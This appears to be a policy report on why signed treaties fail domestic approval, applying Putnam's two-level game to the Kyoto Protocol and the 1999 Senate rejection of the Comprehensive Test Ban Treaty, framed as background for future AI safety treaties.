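# Why negotiated agreements fail at home, and what this means for AI treaties

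## What ratification is and how signed agreements can fail at home

Ratification is the act by which a state accepts the obligations of an international agreement that its government has signed. In many countries, the government first needs the approval of the legislature or, more rarely, of the voters, and sometimes they refuse. The agreement then does not bind that country and, depending on how it was drafted, may not bind any other. A binding international agreement on the safety of artificial intelligence would have to go through the same stages, so earlier refusals are relevant to its chances.

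### From negotiation to entry into force

A treaty begins as a text that negotiators agree on. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which has more than 110 parties, sets the general rules for what follows. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text, unless they choose another rule. Representatives of the states then sign it.

Signing a treaty is usually not enough to bind a state to it. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that signs "subject to ratification" takes on no positive obligations under the treaty and only signals that it intends to take steps towards joining. Some treaties, most of them between two states, do bind on signature, but only if the parties intend them to.

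Signing and ratifying are separate steps largely because of legislatures. *Treaty Signature* (Bradley 2011) traces the separation to the decline of monarchy. A king could commit his country through an agent, and "ratification" merely confirmed that the agent had stayed within his authority. After their revolutions, the United States and France began to reserve the right to decide after signing whether to ratify. Other governments objected, and American officials spent much of the nineteenth century reminding them that signing did not promise ratification. In 1819, Secretary of State John Quincy Adams explained to the Spanish minister that the US Constitution ruled out giving negotiators unlimited powers. The protests eventually stopped, and the modern view is that signing creates no legal duty to ratify.

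Between signing and ratifying a treaty, a state has a limited duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it has made clear that it will not join. Bradley reads the drafting history narrowly. On his reading, a state may not, for instance, build fortifications in a frontier zone that it has just promised to demilitarise, but it need not start complying with the treaty as a whole. A state can end the duty by sending a letter. President Clinton signed the statute of the International Criminal Court in December 2000, and in May 2002 the Bush administration wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party.

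Domestic approval comes between signature and ratification, though people often call the approval "ratification" too. A vote in parliament permits a government to ratify. The state ratifies when the government deposits a signed document with the treaty's custodian, often the UN Secretary-General, and a parliamentary vote without that deposit has no effect abroad. In the United States, the Senate gives its "advice and consent" and the president then ratifies.

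A state that has ratified an agreement may still have to wait for it to enter into force, which is when it becomes binding. The statute of the International Criminal Court required sixty ratifications, and it entered into force in 2002 after reaching that number without the United States. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear test explosions, must be ratified by every state listed in its annex, so a refusal in any one of them keeps it from entering into force. Once a treaty is in force, a party may not use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking it, which gives governments good reason to resolve domestic legal problems first.

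### Who has to approve

Four refusals between 1997 and 2016 recur in discussions of this problem, and they involve different kinds of approval.

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to agree to a treaty, which means 67 if all hundred vote. The Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War with Germany, won 49 votes to 35 in March 1920 and fell seven short. Open defeats like that are unusual. In *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study of its own role, the U.S. Senate counted only three more treaties that it had definitively rejected since Versailles, along with a few that it had voted down but kept technically alive. More often a treaty without enough support never comes to a vote, so a count of lost votes misses most of the treaties that failed. *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, explains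 that the Foreign Relations Committee may decline to act on a treaty, which then stays before the Senate from one Congress to the next.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, belongs to that larger group. The Senate never voted on it, because no president submitted it, though writers often describe it as a treaty that the Senate rejected. The Senate did vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, in 1999, and refused consent.

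An ordinary legislative majority is a lower bar. Bradley notes that France and Germany require parliamentary approval only for certain categories of treaty. The United States also concludes many agreements with simple majorities in both houses of Congress instead of two thirds of the Senate. In late 2016, Colombia's government asked its Congress to approve a revised peace agreement after voters had rejected the original.

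Voters can reject an agreement in a referendum. In 2005, French and Dutch voters rejected the European Constitution, a treaty meant to replace the European Union's existing treaties with a single text. In October 2016, Colombian voters narrowly rejected their government's peace agreement with the FARC, a guerrilla army. The Colombian agreement was not a treaty under Article 2 of the Vienna Convention, which reserves the word for agreements between states, though it often appears in lists of failed treaties. The government sought domestic approval for it, but not ratification in the legal sense.

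Voters in a referendum can only approve or reject the text, but senators can also attach reservations (statements that limit what the country accepts). Each reservation needs only a simple majority, even though the final vote needs two thirds.

### Putnam's two-level game

Most explanations of why governments sign agreements that their own legislatures or voters will refuse start from the political scientist Robert Putnam. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described a national leader as playing at two tables at once. At the international table (Level I), the leader negotiates with foreign counterparts. At the domestic table (Level II), the leader needs the support of legislators, parties, agencies and interest groups. A concession that makes sense at one table may be ruinous at the other, but the leader must agree a single text that works at both. Putnam intended the model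 to cover more than treaties. It fits any two organisations whose negotiators must take a tentative deal back to their members, such as a trade union and an employer, so it also covers the Colombian case.

The central concept is the win-set, which is the set of all possible agreements that would gain approval at home in a yes-or-no vote. The vote has to be yes-or-no because both sides must approve the same text, so a change by either side reopens the negotiation. A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

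A small example shows how much the approval rule matters. Suppose negotiators are discussing a treaty whose strictness can range from 0 (no limits) to 100. Each of the 100 US senators will vote for any treaty up to some personal limit and against anything stricter. If the senators are ranked from most to least willing to accept a strict treaty, the 51st accepts a strictness of up to 60, and the 67th only up to 40. The foreign partner will not sign anything below 50.

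| Approval rule | Votes needed if all 100 vote | US win-set | Deals the partner also accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 0 to 60 | 50 to 60 |
| Two thirds | 67 | 0 to 40 | none |

If the negotiators sign at 55, between 51 and 66 senators will vote yes. The treaty passes under majority rule but fails under the two-thirds rule, even though the senators' positions are the same in both cases.

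A small win-set can also give a negotiator leverage, an idea Putnam took from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose the foreign partner will now go as low as 30. Under majority rule, the two sides could settle anywhere between 30 and 60. Under the two-thirds rule, nothing above 40 can pass, and the American negotiator, who wants a looser treaty, can truthfully say so. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. But the two-thirds rule also raises the risk that talks end with no agreement.

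Putnam thought the size of a win-set depends on three things: what people at home want, the rules for approval, and the negotiators' tactics. On the first, he stressed how much people would lose if there were no agreement. Legislators choose between the agreement and no agreement, so those comfortable with the status quo will turn down deals that others would take. Tactics include favours for particular legislators, such as the public works projects the Carter White House offered to wavering senators over the Panama Canal. In the example above, a favour to a senator who already accepts 60 achieves nothing. The negotiator needs the 67th senator, and everyone ahead of that senator in the line, to accept at least 50.

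The single scale does not account for opponents who want different things. Some Americans opposed the Treaty of Versailles for being too harsh on the defeated powers and others for being too lenient, so moving the text in either direction could not have satisfied both groups. Division at home can also help governments reach an agreement. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to increase public spending, Japan to pursue faster growth, and the United States to free its domestic oil prices. In Putnam's account, a strong minority within each government already supported its policy but could not have got it adopted without the international bargain.

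Putnam pointed out that negotiators who knew the win-set exactly would never bring home an agreement that was sure to lose. In the example, a negotiator who wrongly believes that the 67th senator will go up to 52 signs at 51 and then cannot deliver. Putnam called this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from a government breaking its word by choice. Partners may find it hard to tell the two apart, and fear of involuntary defection can stop an agreement before anyone signs. Misjudgement is the natural explanation for most lost votes, though probably not all, since Putnam noted that a negotiator might submit a trial agreement to show the other side that it cannot pass.

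The model helps explain a past defeat only when there is separate evidence, preferably from before the vote, of what legislators or voters would have accepted and of what changed their minds. Without that evidence, saying that the agreement lay outside the win-set only restates that it lost.

### Approval, durability and domestic legitimacy

An agreement that wins approval may not last. It is durable if it survives later changes of government. Article 42 of the Vienna Convention gives some protection by allowing a party to leave a treaty only under the terms of the treaty or the convention. But where a treaty permits withdrawal, a new government can leave lawfully, however large the majority that approved it.

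Domestic legitimacy might keep a new government in an agreement. An agreement has this legitimacy when a country's legislators, parties and public accept that the government made it properly and that the country should keep it. People who opposed the agreement must accept this too, because some of them are likely to hold office eventually. They do not have to like the agreement. A senator who voted no may still think that the vote was fair and that the country should now keep its word.

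To assess legitimacy in this sense, researchers can check whether opposition parties promise withdrawal in their election programmes, whether legislators who voted against an agreement later vote for the money and laws needed to carry it out, and whether opponents go to court over how the government obtained approval. They can also survey people who dislike an agreement about whether the country should honour it anyway. Each of these signs is imperfect; a party may be silent, for example, because few voters have heard of the agreement. The evidence also has to come from before the change of government that tests the agreement, because a researcher who infers legitimacy from an agreement's survival is only using durability as the measure of legitimacy.

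Refusing to ratify an agreement may be a sound democratic judgement. The text may be a bad bargain, or it may burden people whom the negotiators never consulted. The framers of the US Constitution gave the Senate a role in treaty-making partly to check presidents who might commit the country to something undesirable. Putnam's model implies that leaders who are well insulated from their voters will reach more international agreements, but he added in a footnote that whether this is desirable by democratic standards "is quite another matter". This report therefore uses "failure" to mean only that the legislature or the voters whose approval the government needed did not approve the text it had negotiated. By that definition, Kyoto failed in the United States without a vote, and the first Colombian agreement failed even though a revised one passed within weeks.

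## The Kyoto Protocol and the US Senate, 1997–2001

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution describing the kind of climate treaty the country should not sign. Five months later, in Kyoto, American negotiators agreed to such a treaty. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The case poses a problem for Putnam's model because the senators had publicly stated their position in advance, which should have made the win-set hard to misjudge.

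### The Berlin Mandate and the Byrd–Hagel resolution

In 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and the Senate approved it. The convention set industrialised countries a non-binding goal of returning their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and most were soon on course to miss it. In 1995 the parties met in Berlin and agreed to negotiate numerical limits for the years after 2000. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, exempted developing countries, including China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, from any new commitments.

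Legislators had already asked for assurances at a House committee hearing in March 1995 that the United States would not sign a treaty that left out major emitters (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010, *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol*). The administration accepted the mandate anyway. In July 1996 it also called for the new limits to be legally binding.

Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, responded in June 1997 with a resolution. The text in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997) contains two conditions:

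- The United States should not sign an agreement that would "mandate new commitments to limit or reduce greenhouse gas emissions" for industrialised countries, unless it also bound developing countries to "new specific scheduled commitments" of the same kind "within the same compliance period".
- Nor should it sign an agreement that "would result in serious harm to the economy of the United States".

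The resolution expressed only the sense of the Senate, so it had no legal force and the president could still sign a treaty. But any treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate to be ratified, and on 25 July all 95 senators who voted supported the resolution.

### How the Kyoto text measured up

Negotiators finished the protocol on 11 December 1997. The United States accepted a target of 7 per cent below its 1990 emissions, averaged over 2008 to 2012. The administration estimated the real cut at about 3 per cent, because the final rules gave more credit for forests and used a later baseline for three of the six gases.

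The protocol set no new limits for developing countries. China and its allies in the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, had refused to accept any. Industrialised countries could earn credits by paying for projects in the developing world, but the host countries took on no targets. The protocol therefore failed the first condition, even on Byrd's lenient reading. He had told the Senate that he wanted developing countries to make "unique and binding commitments of a pace and kind consistent with their industrialization", not the same cuts as everyone else.

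The economic condition is harder to apply because it depends on a forecast. Byrd told the Senate that Kyoto met neither condition (Congressional Record, 1998), but on the economy he argued only that nobody could rule out serious damage, since the administration had not published an analysis. In early 1998, the protocol had therefore clearly failed only one of the two conditions.

### What the unanimous vote concealed

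The 95 senators who voted for the resolution wanted different things, as the floor debate shows (Congressional Record, 1997). John Kerry, a Democrat who favoured a treaty, called the resolution's backers a "strange hybrid" and said that some of them wanted no treaty at all. James Inhofe thought the resolution was too weak and promised to oppose ratification whatever happened to the resolution. Jon Kyl objected to any legally binding limits, and complained that the wording implied the Senate might accept them if developing countries did too.

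Other senators wanted a treaty and hoped to improve it. Patty Murray thanked Byrd for strengthening the American bargaining position and offered the administration her support. Byrd believed that humans were probably warming the climate and wanted action to begin. He said he was not out to kill the treaty, but added that if it let developing countries off, "count me in on the assassination of the treaty".

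The sponsors also disagreed with each other. Hagel opposed any form of emissions trading, in which a country that cuts more than it has to can sell the surplus to another. Byrd thought trading might protect American industry and that negotiators should explore it. Senators also interpreted the phrase "within the same compliance period" differently. Kerry thought it allowed a poorer country several extra years to reach its target. Trent Lott, the majority leader, took it to mean the same regulations at the same time.

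Democrats could also vote yes without defying their president, because Timothy Wirth, the State Department official in charge of the negotiations, had told a committee that the resolution was "largely on the button". The vote is good evidence that a treaty without developing-country commitments would have lost. It is much weaker evidence of how many senators would have voted for a treaty that had them, and 34 opponents could have blocked that one as well. A binding target for China might have won over Byrd, but it would not have changed Inhofe's vote.

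### The dispute over costs

The senators had made economic harm a condition, but in July 1997 nobody knew how much harm a treaty would do. That month the administration gave up on an economic model it had been promising for more than a year. Opponents used other figures for job losses and rarely explained the assumptions behind them. Jack Kemp, a former Republican vice-presidential candidate, cited an estimate by the consultancy Charles River Associates that implied 250,000 lost jobs. Senators quoted a figure of 1.25 to 1.5 million from the AFL–CIO, the main American union federation, and Wendell Ford of Kentucky spoke of up to 600,000 a year.

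Official estimates came only after Kyoto, and they were even further apart. In October 1998 the Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical agency, projected costs of $100 billion to $397 billion a year, according to *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* (Ben Lieberman, 2009), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. A few months earlier, the president's Council of Economic Advisers had estimated $7 billion to $12 billion.

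Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how much of the target the United States could meet without cutting its own energy emissions. In the agency's most expensive case, those emissions had to fall the full 7 per cent below 1990 levels. In its cheapest case, they could rise to 24 per cent above 1990 levels, because foreign permits, forests and cuts in other gases would make up the rest. For its figure, the Council assumed efficient worldwide trading that included large developing countries. The administration's low estimate therefore depended on much the same participation that the senators had demanded and the negotiators had failed to get.

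Neither estimate settled whether Kyoto would do "serious harm", because the rules for emissions trading were still under negotiation. Byrd doubted that the United States could meet its target without a robust trading system. By his account, the country would have to cut its emissions by 2008–2012 to over 30 per cent below what they would otherwise have been. Senators could reasonably conclude that Kyoto met the condition if they expected cheap permits, or that it did not if they expected tight restrictions on trading.

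### The campaign against the treaty

Business and organised labour, which often oppose each other in Washington, both attacked the draft treaty. The National Association of Manufacturers warned that investment would move to developing countries, and the AFL–CIO's executive council said an agreement could not work unless it bound those countries to the same commitments. In November 1996, eighteen farm and food organisations had written to President Clinton to complain that nobody had consulted them. They mentioned possible limits on diesel, fertiliser and livestock, and said they might take their concerns to Congress during ratification. The American Farm Bureau predicted that energy costs could rise by as much as half.

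Like the senators, these groups wanted different things. The unions objected mainly to the exemption for developing countries, which a different text could have removed. The farm organisations asked the administration to drop its support for binding limits until scientists agreed more firmly that the limits were justified.

An industry coalition also paid for advertisements against the treaty under the slogan "It's not global, and it won't work". The advertisements began in September 1997, too late to affect the July vote, though earlier lobbying may have helped to produce it. Barbara Mikulski, a Democrat from Maryland, gave jobs as her only reason for supporting the resolution, and several senators recited the union's figures. But Byrd and Ford represented coal miners and would have had reason to worry about a limit on carbon dioxide even without a campaign. The clearest effect of the unions'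 position was to make opposition easier for Democrats, who might not have wanted to repeat only the manufacturers' arguments.

### Senators in Kyoto

On the resolution's recommendation, Senate leaders set up a bipartisan group to monitor the talks, chaired by Hagel. He, Kerry, John Chafee, Joseph Lieberman, Max Baucus and Mike Enzi went to Kyoto with the American delegation. The group was meant to keep the negotiators from agreeing to a treaty the Senate would not approve, but they did so anyway. Senators who follow a negotiation can warn the negotiators about what will not pass, and can later vouch for the result to their colleagues.

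The group was formed too late to change the main problem, the exemption, which the parties had agreed on more than two years earlier. American senators also had little influence over China and its allies, the countries that would have had to give it up. The negotiators already had warnings from the resolution and from Byrd, who had said on the Senate floor that a promise from developing countries to negotiate later was "simply unacceptable".

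The group was also poorly placed to win votes. Kerry, Chafee, Lieberman and Baucus already favoured a treaty with binding limits. Hagel doubted the science and opposed emissions trading, the American team's main achievement in Kyoto. The team had also secured a later start to the target period than the Europeans wanted and an exemption for some multinational military operations. Byrd praised these results but still saw virtually no chance of winning two thirds of the Senate.

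### Signature and repudiation

Byrd asked Clinton not to sign the protocol. He feared that developing countries would take a signature as proof that American demands were not serious, and would hold out longer. The administration waited almost a year, then signed in November 1998, within 24 hours of Argentina's president announcing at a conference in Buenos Aires that his country would voluntarily accept a binding target. China and India did not follow Argentina. One American interviewed by Hovi and colleagues said the White House would not submit the treaty without commitments from key developing countries, because it knew the Senate would have "shredded" the treaty.

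George W. Bush opposed Kyoto in his 2000 election campaign but promised to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants. After he took office, some companies lobbied against that promise. The Ecologist's *Why did George W Bush pull out of the Kyoto Protocol?* describes a memo of 1 March 2001 in which Haley Barbour, a lobbyist for a utility company, urged Vice President Cheney to keep Bush from siding with people who regarded carbon dioxide as a pollutant. Within weeks, Bush wrote to Hagel, dropping the promise and restating his opposition to Kyoto. The New Statesman attributed the decision to pressure from business and conservatives. Since Bush had opposed the protocol all along, the lobbying better explains why he broke his promise than why he rejected Kyoto.

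According to edie's *Bush pulls out of Kyoto Protocol*, Bush said publicly on 29 March that the protocol exempted many countries and would seriously harm the American economy. His objections matched the Senate's two conditions almost word for word. The United States had never become a party to the protocol, so it had nothing to pull out of, despite the headline. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2001), Hagel said that Bush had "merely stated the obvious". The protocol entered into force without the United States in 2005.

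### The case against Kyoto on its merits

The strongest argument against the treaty was that its limits applied only to industrialised countries and so could not have stabilised the climate for long. Senators in 1997 cited projections that by about 2015 China would emit more than the United States, and developing countries as a group would emit more than industrialised ones. Both happened sooner. Ben Lieberman notes that the developing world's emissions moved ahead in 2005 and that China had passed the United States by 2009.

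Opponents also argued that the exemption would move emissions instead of reducing them. A study from the Energy Department's Argonne National Laboratory examined six energy-intensive industries, including steel, aluminium and chemicals, and projected a 30 per cent fall in US steel production and the closure of every primary aluminium plant by 2010. Byrd described the study's most alarming results as a worst case, but it was plausible that production would move to exempt countries. Several supporters of a treaty, including Kerry, accepted the related argument that exempt countries would have little reason to give up their exemption and cost advantage later.

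Defenders of the exemption reasonably argued that industrialised countries should go first because they had caused most of the build-up of greenhouse gases, emitted far more per person and could better afford to act. But that did not justify exempting China from every obligation, and Byrd's version of the condition would have allowed China a later and looser target. Opponents had a weaker case when they disputed the science. Hagel cited satellite data that appeared to show slight cooling. Kerry replied that the satellites measured temperatures high in the atmosphere and that surface thermometers showed warming, which has since continued.

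### Why negotiators agreed to a treaty that could not pass

Hovi and colleagues put three explanations to 26 negotiators, officials and observers from Germany, Norway and the United States. They gave the least support to the explanation that European governments preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a modest one with it. Several pointed out that the Europeans had made large concessions to keep the Americans in, and that few people in Kyoto expected the treaty to survive without them.

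More of the interviewees thought other delegations had misjudged the Senate. One German recalled that most delegations overestimated the president's power to push a treaty through. Another said the delegations had treated the vote as "just another resolution", the kind parliaments pass and governments ignore. This may explain why the Europeans thought they had a deal, but it cannot explain the behaviour of the Americans, who knew the two-thirds rule and had seen the vote.

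The most popular explanation, and the most disputed, was that the Clinton administration had already given up on the Senate and wanted an agreement that would make it look good on climate change. As evidence, interviewees said the American delegation had held out for a target at 1990 levels until Vice President Al Gore arrived and told it to be more flexible. Critics replied that the administration kept looking for a version that could pass, and that Clinton and Gore cared about the problem. Another objection is that a president who mainly wanted to blame Republicans would have sent the treaty to the Senate and made them vote it down.

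These interviews took place a decade after Kyoto, when people had had time to settle on a story, and included no one from a developing country. A statement made at the time is better evidence. In October 1997 Clinton called for "meaningful participation" by developing countries. That same week, according to Hagel's remarks to the Senate in the Congressional Record (1997), the American negotiator in Bonn said that the US proposal imposed "no new substantive commitments on developing countries now". Their obligations would come from later talks. Byrd had rejected that sequence in July, so the administration went to Kyoto with a plan it knew the resolution's main author would not accept. It may have hoped to bring in China and India before any vote, or it may have cared more about having a treaty to show. The record fits both explanations, and different officials may have had different reasons.

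Another possibility is that no text could have satisfied both the Senate and the other governments, which is probably true of the talks as they stood in 1997. Byrd required a binding commitment from China, and China refused to give one. The resolution did give American negotiators some leverage, and a German interviewee said they used it to win concessions on trading and forests. Europeans could make those concessions, but only developing countries could give up their exemption, and under the Berlin Mandate they did not have to. *The Kyoto Protocol*, a quantitative study of two-level bargaining and European integration, concludes that ratification constraints had no effect on the bargaining, which is hard to reconcile with the German interviewee's account.

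The Senate might have approved a voluntary treaty, as it had in 1992, but the Europeans wanted binding targets. Governments did not settle on a system in which each country sets its own targets until the Paris Agreement of 2015. Nobody knows whether 67 senators would have accepted binding targets for every country, because they were never offered such a treaty. If there was an avoidable mistake, it was probably made in Berlin in 1995, when the administration accepted the exemption for developing countries after members of Congress had warned against it.

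## The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in the US Senate, 1999

On 13 October 1999, three years after President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, the Senate rejected it. 48 senators voted for the treaty, 51 voted against it and one answered "present". Kyoto, which never reached a Senate vote, had involved the same president, the same Republican majority and many of the same senators. But senators had announced their conditions for Kyoto in 1997, before the negotiators finished, whereas the test ban's opponents kept quiet until they had enough votes to defeat it.

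### What the treaty bans and how it is monitored

Countries that join the treaty promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and to prevent such explosions on territory they control. Earlier treaties were narrower. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and a 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) describes the newer treaty's standard as "zero-yield". This standard prohibits any test that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small, but allows "subcritical" experiments, which do not produce one.

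According to *A Closer Look* (Kuchta, 2001), the treaty's monitoring system has 337 facilities. Most of them are stations that record seismic waves, sound in the oceans and atmosphere, or radioactive material in the air. A government that suspects a test can also request an on-site inspection, which 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve. The monitoring stations already operate, but inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

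The treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its annex ratify it, including the United States. These states had nuclear reactors when the treaty was negotiated. When the Senate voted, 26 of them had ratified.

### Two years without a hearing

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. It went to the Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman, Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, opposed it. In January 1998 Helms told the president that he would hold no hearings until the administration submitted the Kyoto Protocol and a set of changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Submitting the Kyoto Protocol would have invited defeat, because the Senate had passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution only six months earlier.

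The White House did little to overcome Helms's opposition, according to Daryl Kimball's *What Went Wrong*, published by the Arms Control Association. Kimball directed a coalition of groups that supported the treaty. Officials hoped the Russian parliament would ratify START II, a separate arms reduction treaty, so that they could send Helms the missile-defence changes he wanted, but the parliament did not ratify it in time. The administration appointed nobody to run a campaign for the test ban, and in the first half of 1999 Clinton's impeachment trial and the war over Kosovo took up most of Washington's attention.

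On 20 July 1999, all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking for hearings. Helms refused and suggested to one of them, Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, that he write to the president about Kyoto instead. In September, Dorgan threatened to obstruct the Senate's ordinary business until its leaders scheduled a debate.

Republican opponents had meanwhile been counting votes. Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had objected to binding emissions limits in 1997, lobbied uncommitted Republicans in private, with help from James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defence and of energy. By Kyl's account, 34 senators, enough to block the treaty, had agreed to vote no by 14 September. By the end of the month he had 42. The treaty's supporters did not know about this. They had been gathering endorsements in public, including from 32 Nobel laureates in physics and four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff,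 the country's most senior military officers.

On 22 September, Democratic leaders met Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, and agreed to propose a non-binding resolution calling for a vote by the end of March 2000. They discussed whether Trent Lott, the majority leader, might respond by scheduling a vote at short notice and thought it unlikely, but he did so a week later.

### The short debate and the failed postponement

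Lott first offered ten hours of debate and a vote by 7 October. The Democrats bargained and on 1 October accepted 18 hours of debate, with a vote no earlier than 12 October. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* reports that the Senate would also bypass the Foreign Relations Committee, and that each party's leaders could propose only one amendment. This limit meant that supporters could not attach a long list of negotiated conditions, as they had to win over sceptics of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

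Democrats had several reasons to accept a bad offer. They had demanded a vote for months and would have looked foolish turning one down. If they refused, the treaty would probably not come up again until 2001, after the next presidential election. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on Helms's committee, would rather lose an open vote than let the treaty die there. Some of his colleagues expected to win at least a majority, which they could use in the 2000 campaign. White House staff did not think they could persuade enough Republicans in two weeks, so they advised the Democrats to refuse.

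Senate committees then held three days of hearings. The White House pointed out that a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles had received 23 days of hearings and nine days on the Senate floor. By 5 October, before the hearings had finished, Lott and the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, both knew that the treaty would lose and were discussing how to postpone the vote. Lott wanted Clinton to request a delay and to promise not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton requested the delay in writing on 11 October but would not make the promise. The next day 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter supporting a delay. Daschle offered not to bring up the treaty until 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances", and Lott tentatively agreed.

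Because the Senate had set the schedule by unanimous consent, any one senator could block a change to it. Helms, Kyl, James Inhofe, Paul Coverdell and Bob Smith of New Hampshire told Lott they would. Smith said on the floor that a delay would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty, and that there was "no conservative victory in that".

The Democrats had one more chance to prevent a vote on the treaty. The Senate had turned to a farm spending bill and needed a majority vote to return to the treaty. The motion to return would have failed if five of the 24 Republicans who had signed the letter had voted against it, but none did. The U.S. Department of State's *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999) records that the motion passed 55–45 along party lines. Lott controlled the schedule, and Republicans treated the vote as a test of loyalty to him, including the four who voted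 for the treaty later that day.

Those four were John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith and Arlen Specter, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). Every Democrat joined them except Robert Byrd, who had complained about the hurried procedure and answered "present". The treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed.

### Whether small tests could be detected

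Both sides accepted that some explosions would be too small for the monitors to detect, but disagreed about whether those explosions mattered. Secretary of Defence William Cohen and General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that such tests would have no military significance. Paul Robinson, director of Sandia National Laboratories, testified that tests below a kiloton could be useful for certain weapon designs, and that monitors would probably never be able to identify those tests.

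Kimball replied to Robinson that designers learn too little from tests below a few hundred tons to know whether a whole modern thermonuclear weapon works. In such a weapon, one nuclear explosion sets off a second, larger one. He therefore thought a treaty was verifiable enough if a government would risk more by cheating than it could gain. He and Robinson may both have been right, since Robinson did not say that small tests would help with that kind of weapon.

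Some opponents set a stricter standard. In a Heritage Foundation paper, *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Spring (2011) argued that a ban on explosions of every size is unverifiable if any explosion can escape detection. He added that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so other governments might allow themselves small tests that the United States considers illegal. The State Department has given this second argument some support by reporting since 2019 that Russia carried out experiments with more than zero yield, which Russia denies.

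The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the question in 2002 and judged that a country could not be confident of hiding an underground explosion larger than one or two kilotons. Their 2012 update found that monitoring had become better than people had expected in 1999. But neither finding could meet Spring's standard, because a zero-yield ban also covers explosions a thousand times smaller.

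### Whether warheads stay reliable without testing

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. Since then it has maintained its warheads through its stockpile stewardship programme, in which scientists take sample weapons apart, replace ageing components, run computer simulations and conduct subcritical experiments. In 1999 the programme cost $4.5 billion a year, and Schlesinger told senators that it would not be fully working for another ten years. He argued that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline without tests, and he particularly disliked a ban with no end date.

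The directors of the three weapons laboratories, Robinson, John Browne of Los Alamos and Bruce Tarter of Lawrence Livermore, testified on 7 October that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that they could not guarantee the programme would succeed. When Carl Levin, a Democrat, pressed them, they said they supported the treaty if Congress fully funded the programme and the Senate adopted six safeguards that Clinton had announced in 1995. The next day they wrote in a joint letter that they were confident a well-supported programme could maintain the nuclear deterrent without testing. These statements are consistent, because the directors could be confident without being able to give a guarantee. But opponents quoted the cautious testimony in the floor debate, which opened on the day the letter appeared.

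The last safeguard addressed Schlesinger's objection to a permanent ban. If officials could no longer certify a weapon essential to the deterrent, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty, which allows a country to leave when its supreme national interests are at stake. A sceptic could still doubt that any president would withdraw, since doing so would give other countries a reason to test as well.

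Lott and Kyl also cited a 1987 Livermore report, which found that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that in three quarters of these cases only testing had revealed the problem. Kimball replied with a 1996 study by the three laboratories, which had recorded about 830 defects between 1958 and 1993. Tests had revealed fewer than 1 per cent of these, nearly all in weapon types that had since left the arsenal. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the 1987 report counted designs and the 1996 study counted individual defects. Kimball's figures are more relevant to the weapons that the country still had in 1999.

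The physicist Richard Garwin told senators that warheads would work as well as ever if engineers rebuilt them to their original specifications. Kimball agreed and thought changing the designs was much riskier. The treaty would therefore have restricted the United States most if it wanted new kinds of warhead, as some opponents did.

In 2002 the National Academies' experts concluded that the United States could keep its existing weapons safe and reliable without testing if it funded the work. The National Research Council's follow-up report, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), found that the technical means of doing so were better than the earlier review had anticipated. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), which supports the treaty, summarises the 2012 report as finding no technical reason to resume testing, though its panel had "legitimate concerns" about maintaining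 the necessary capabilities. In August 2024 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, also said there were "no technical reasons" to test. Schlesinger's prediction has not come true so far, but senators in 1999 had none of this evidence, and much of the programme they were asked to rely on was unfinished.

### Politics or substance

Lott said after the vote that politics had played no part and that the treaty was unverifiable and "fundamentally flawed". Kagan (1999) praised the Senate in *Senate Republicans' Finest Hour* for acting responsibly and courageously. The Ashbrook Center's *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* noted that opponents included moderates such as Olympia Snowe and Richard Lugar, who had consistently supported arms control. Spring added that the treaty's supporters had demanded a vote and accepted the schedule,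 and in his view they objected to the procedure only because they lost.

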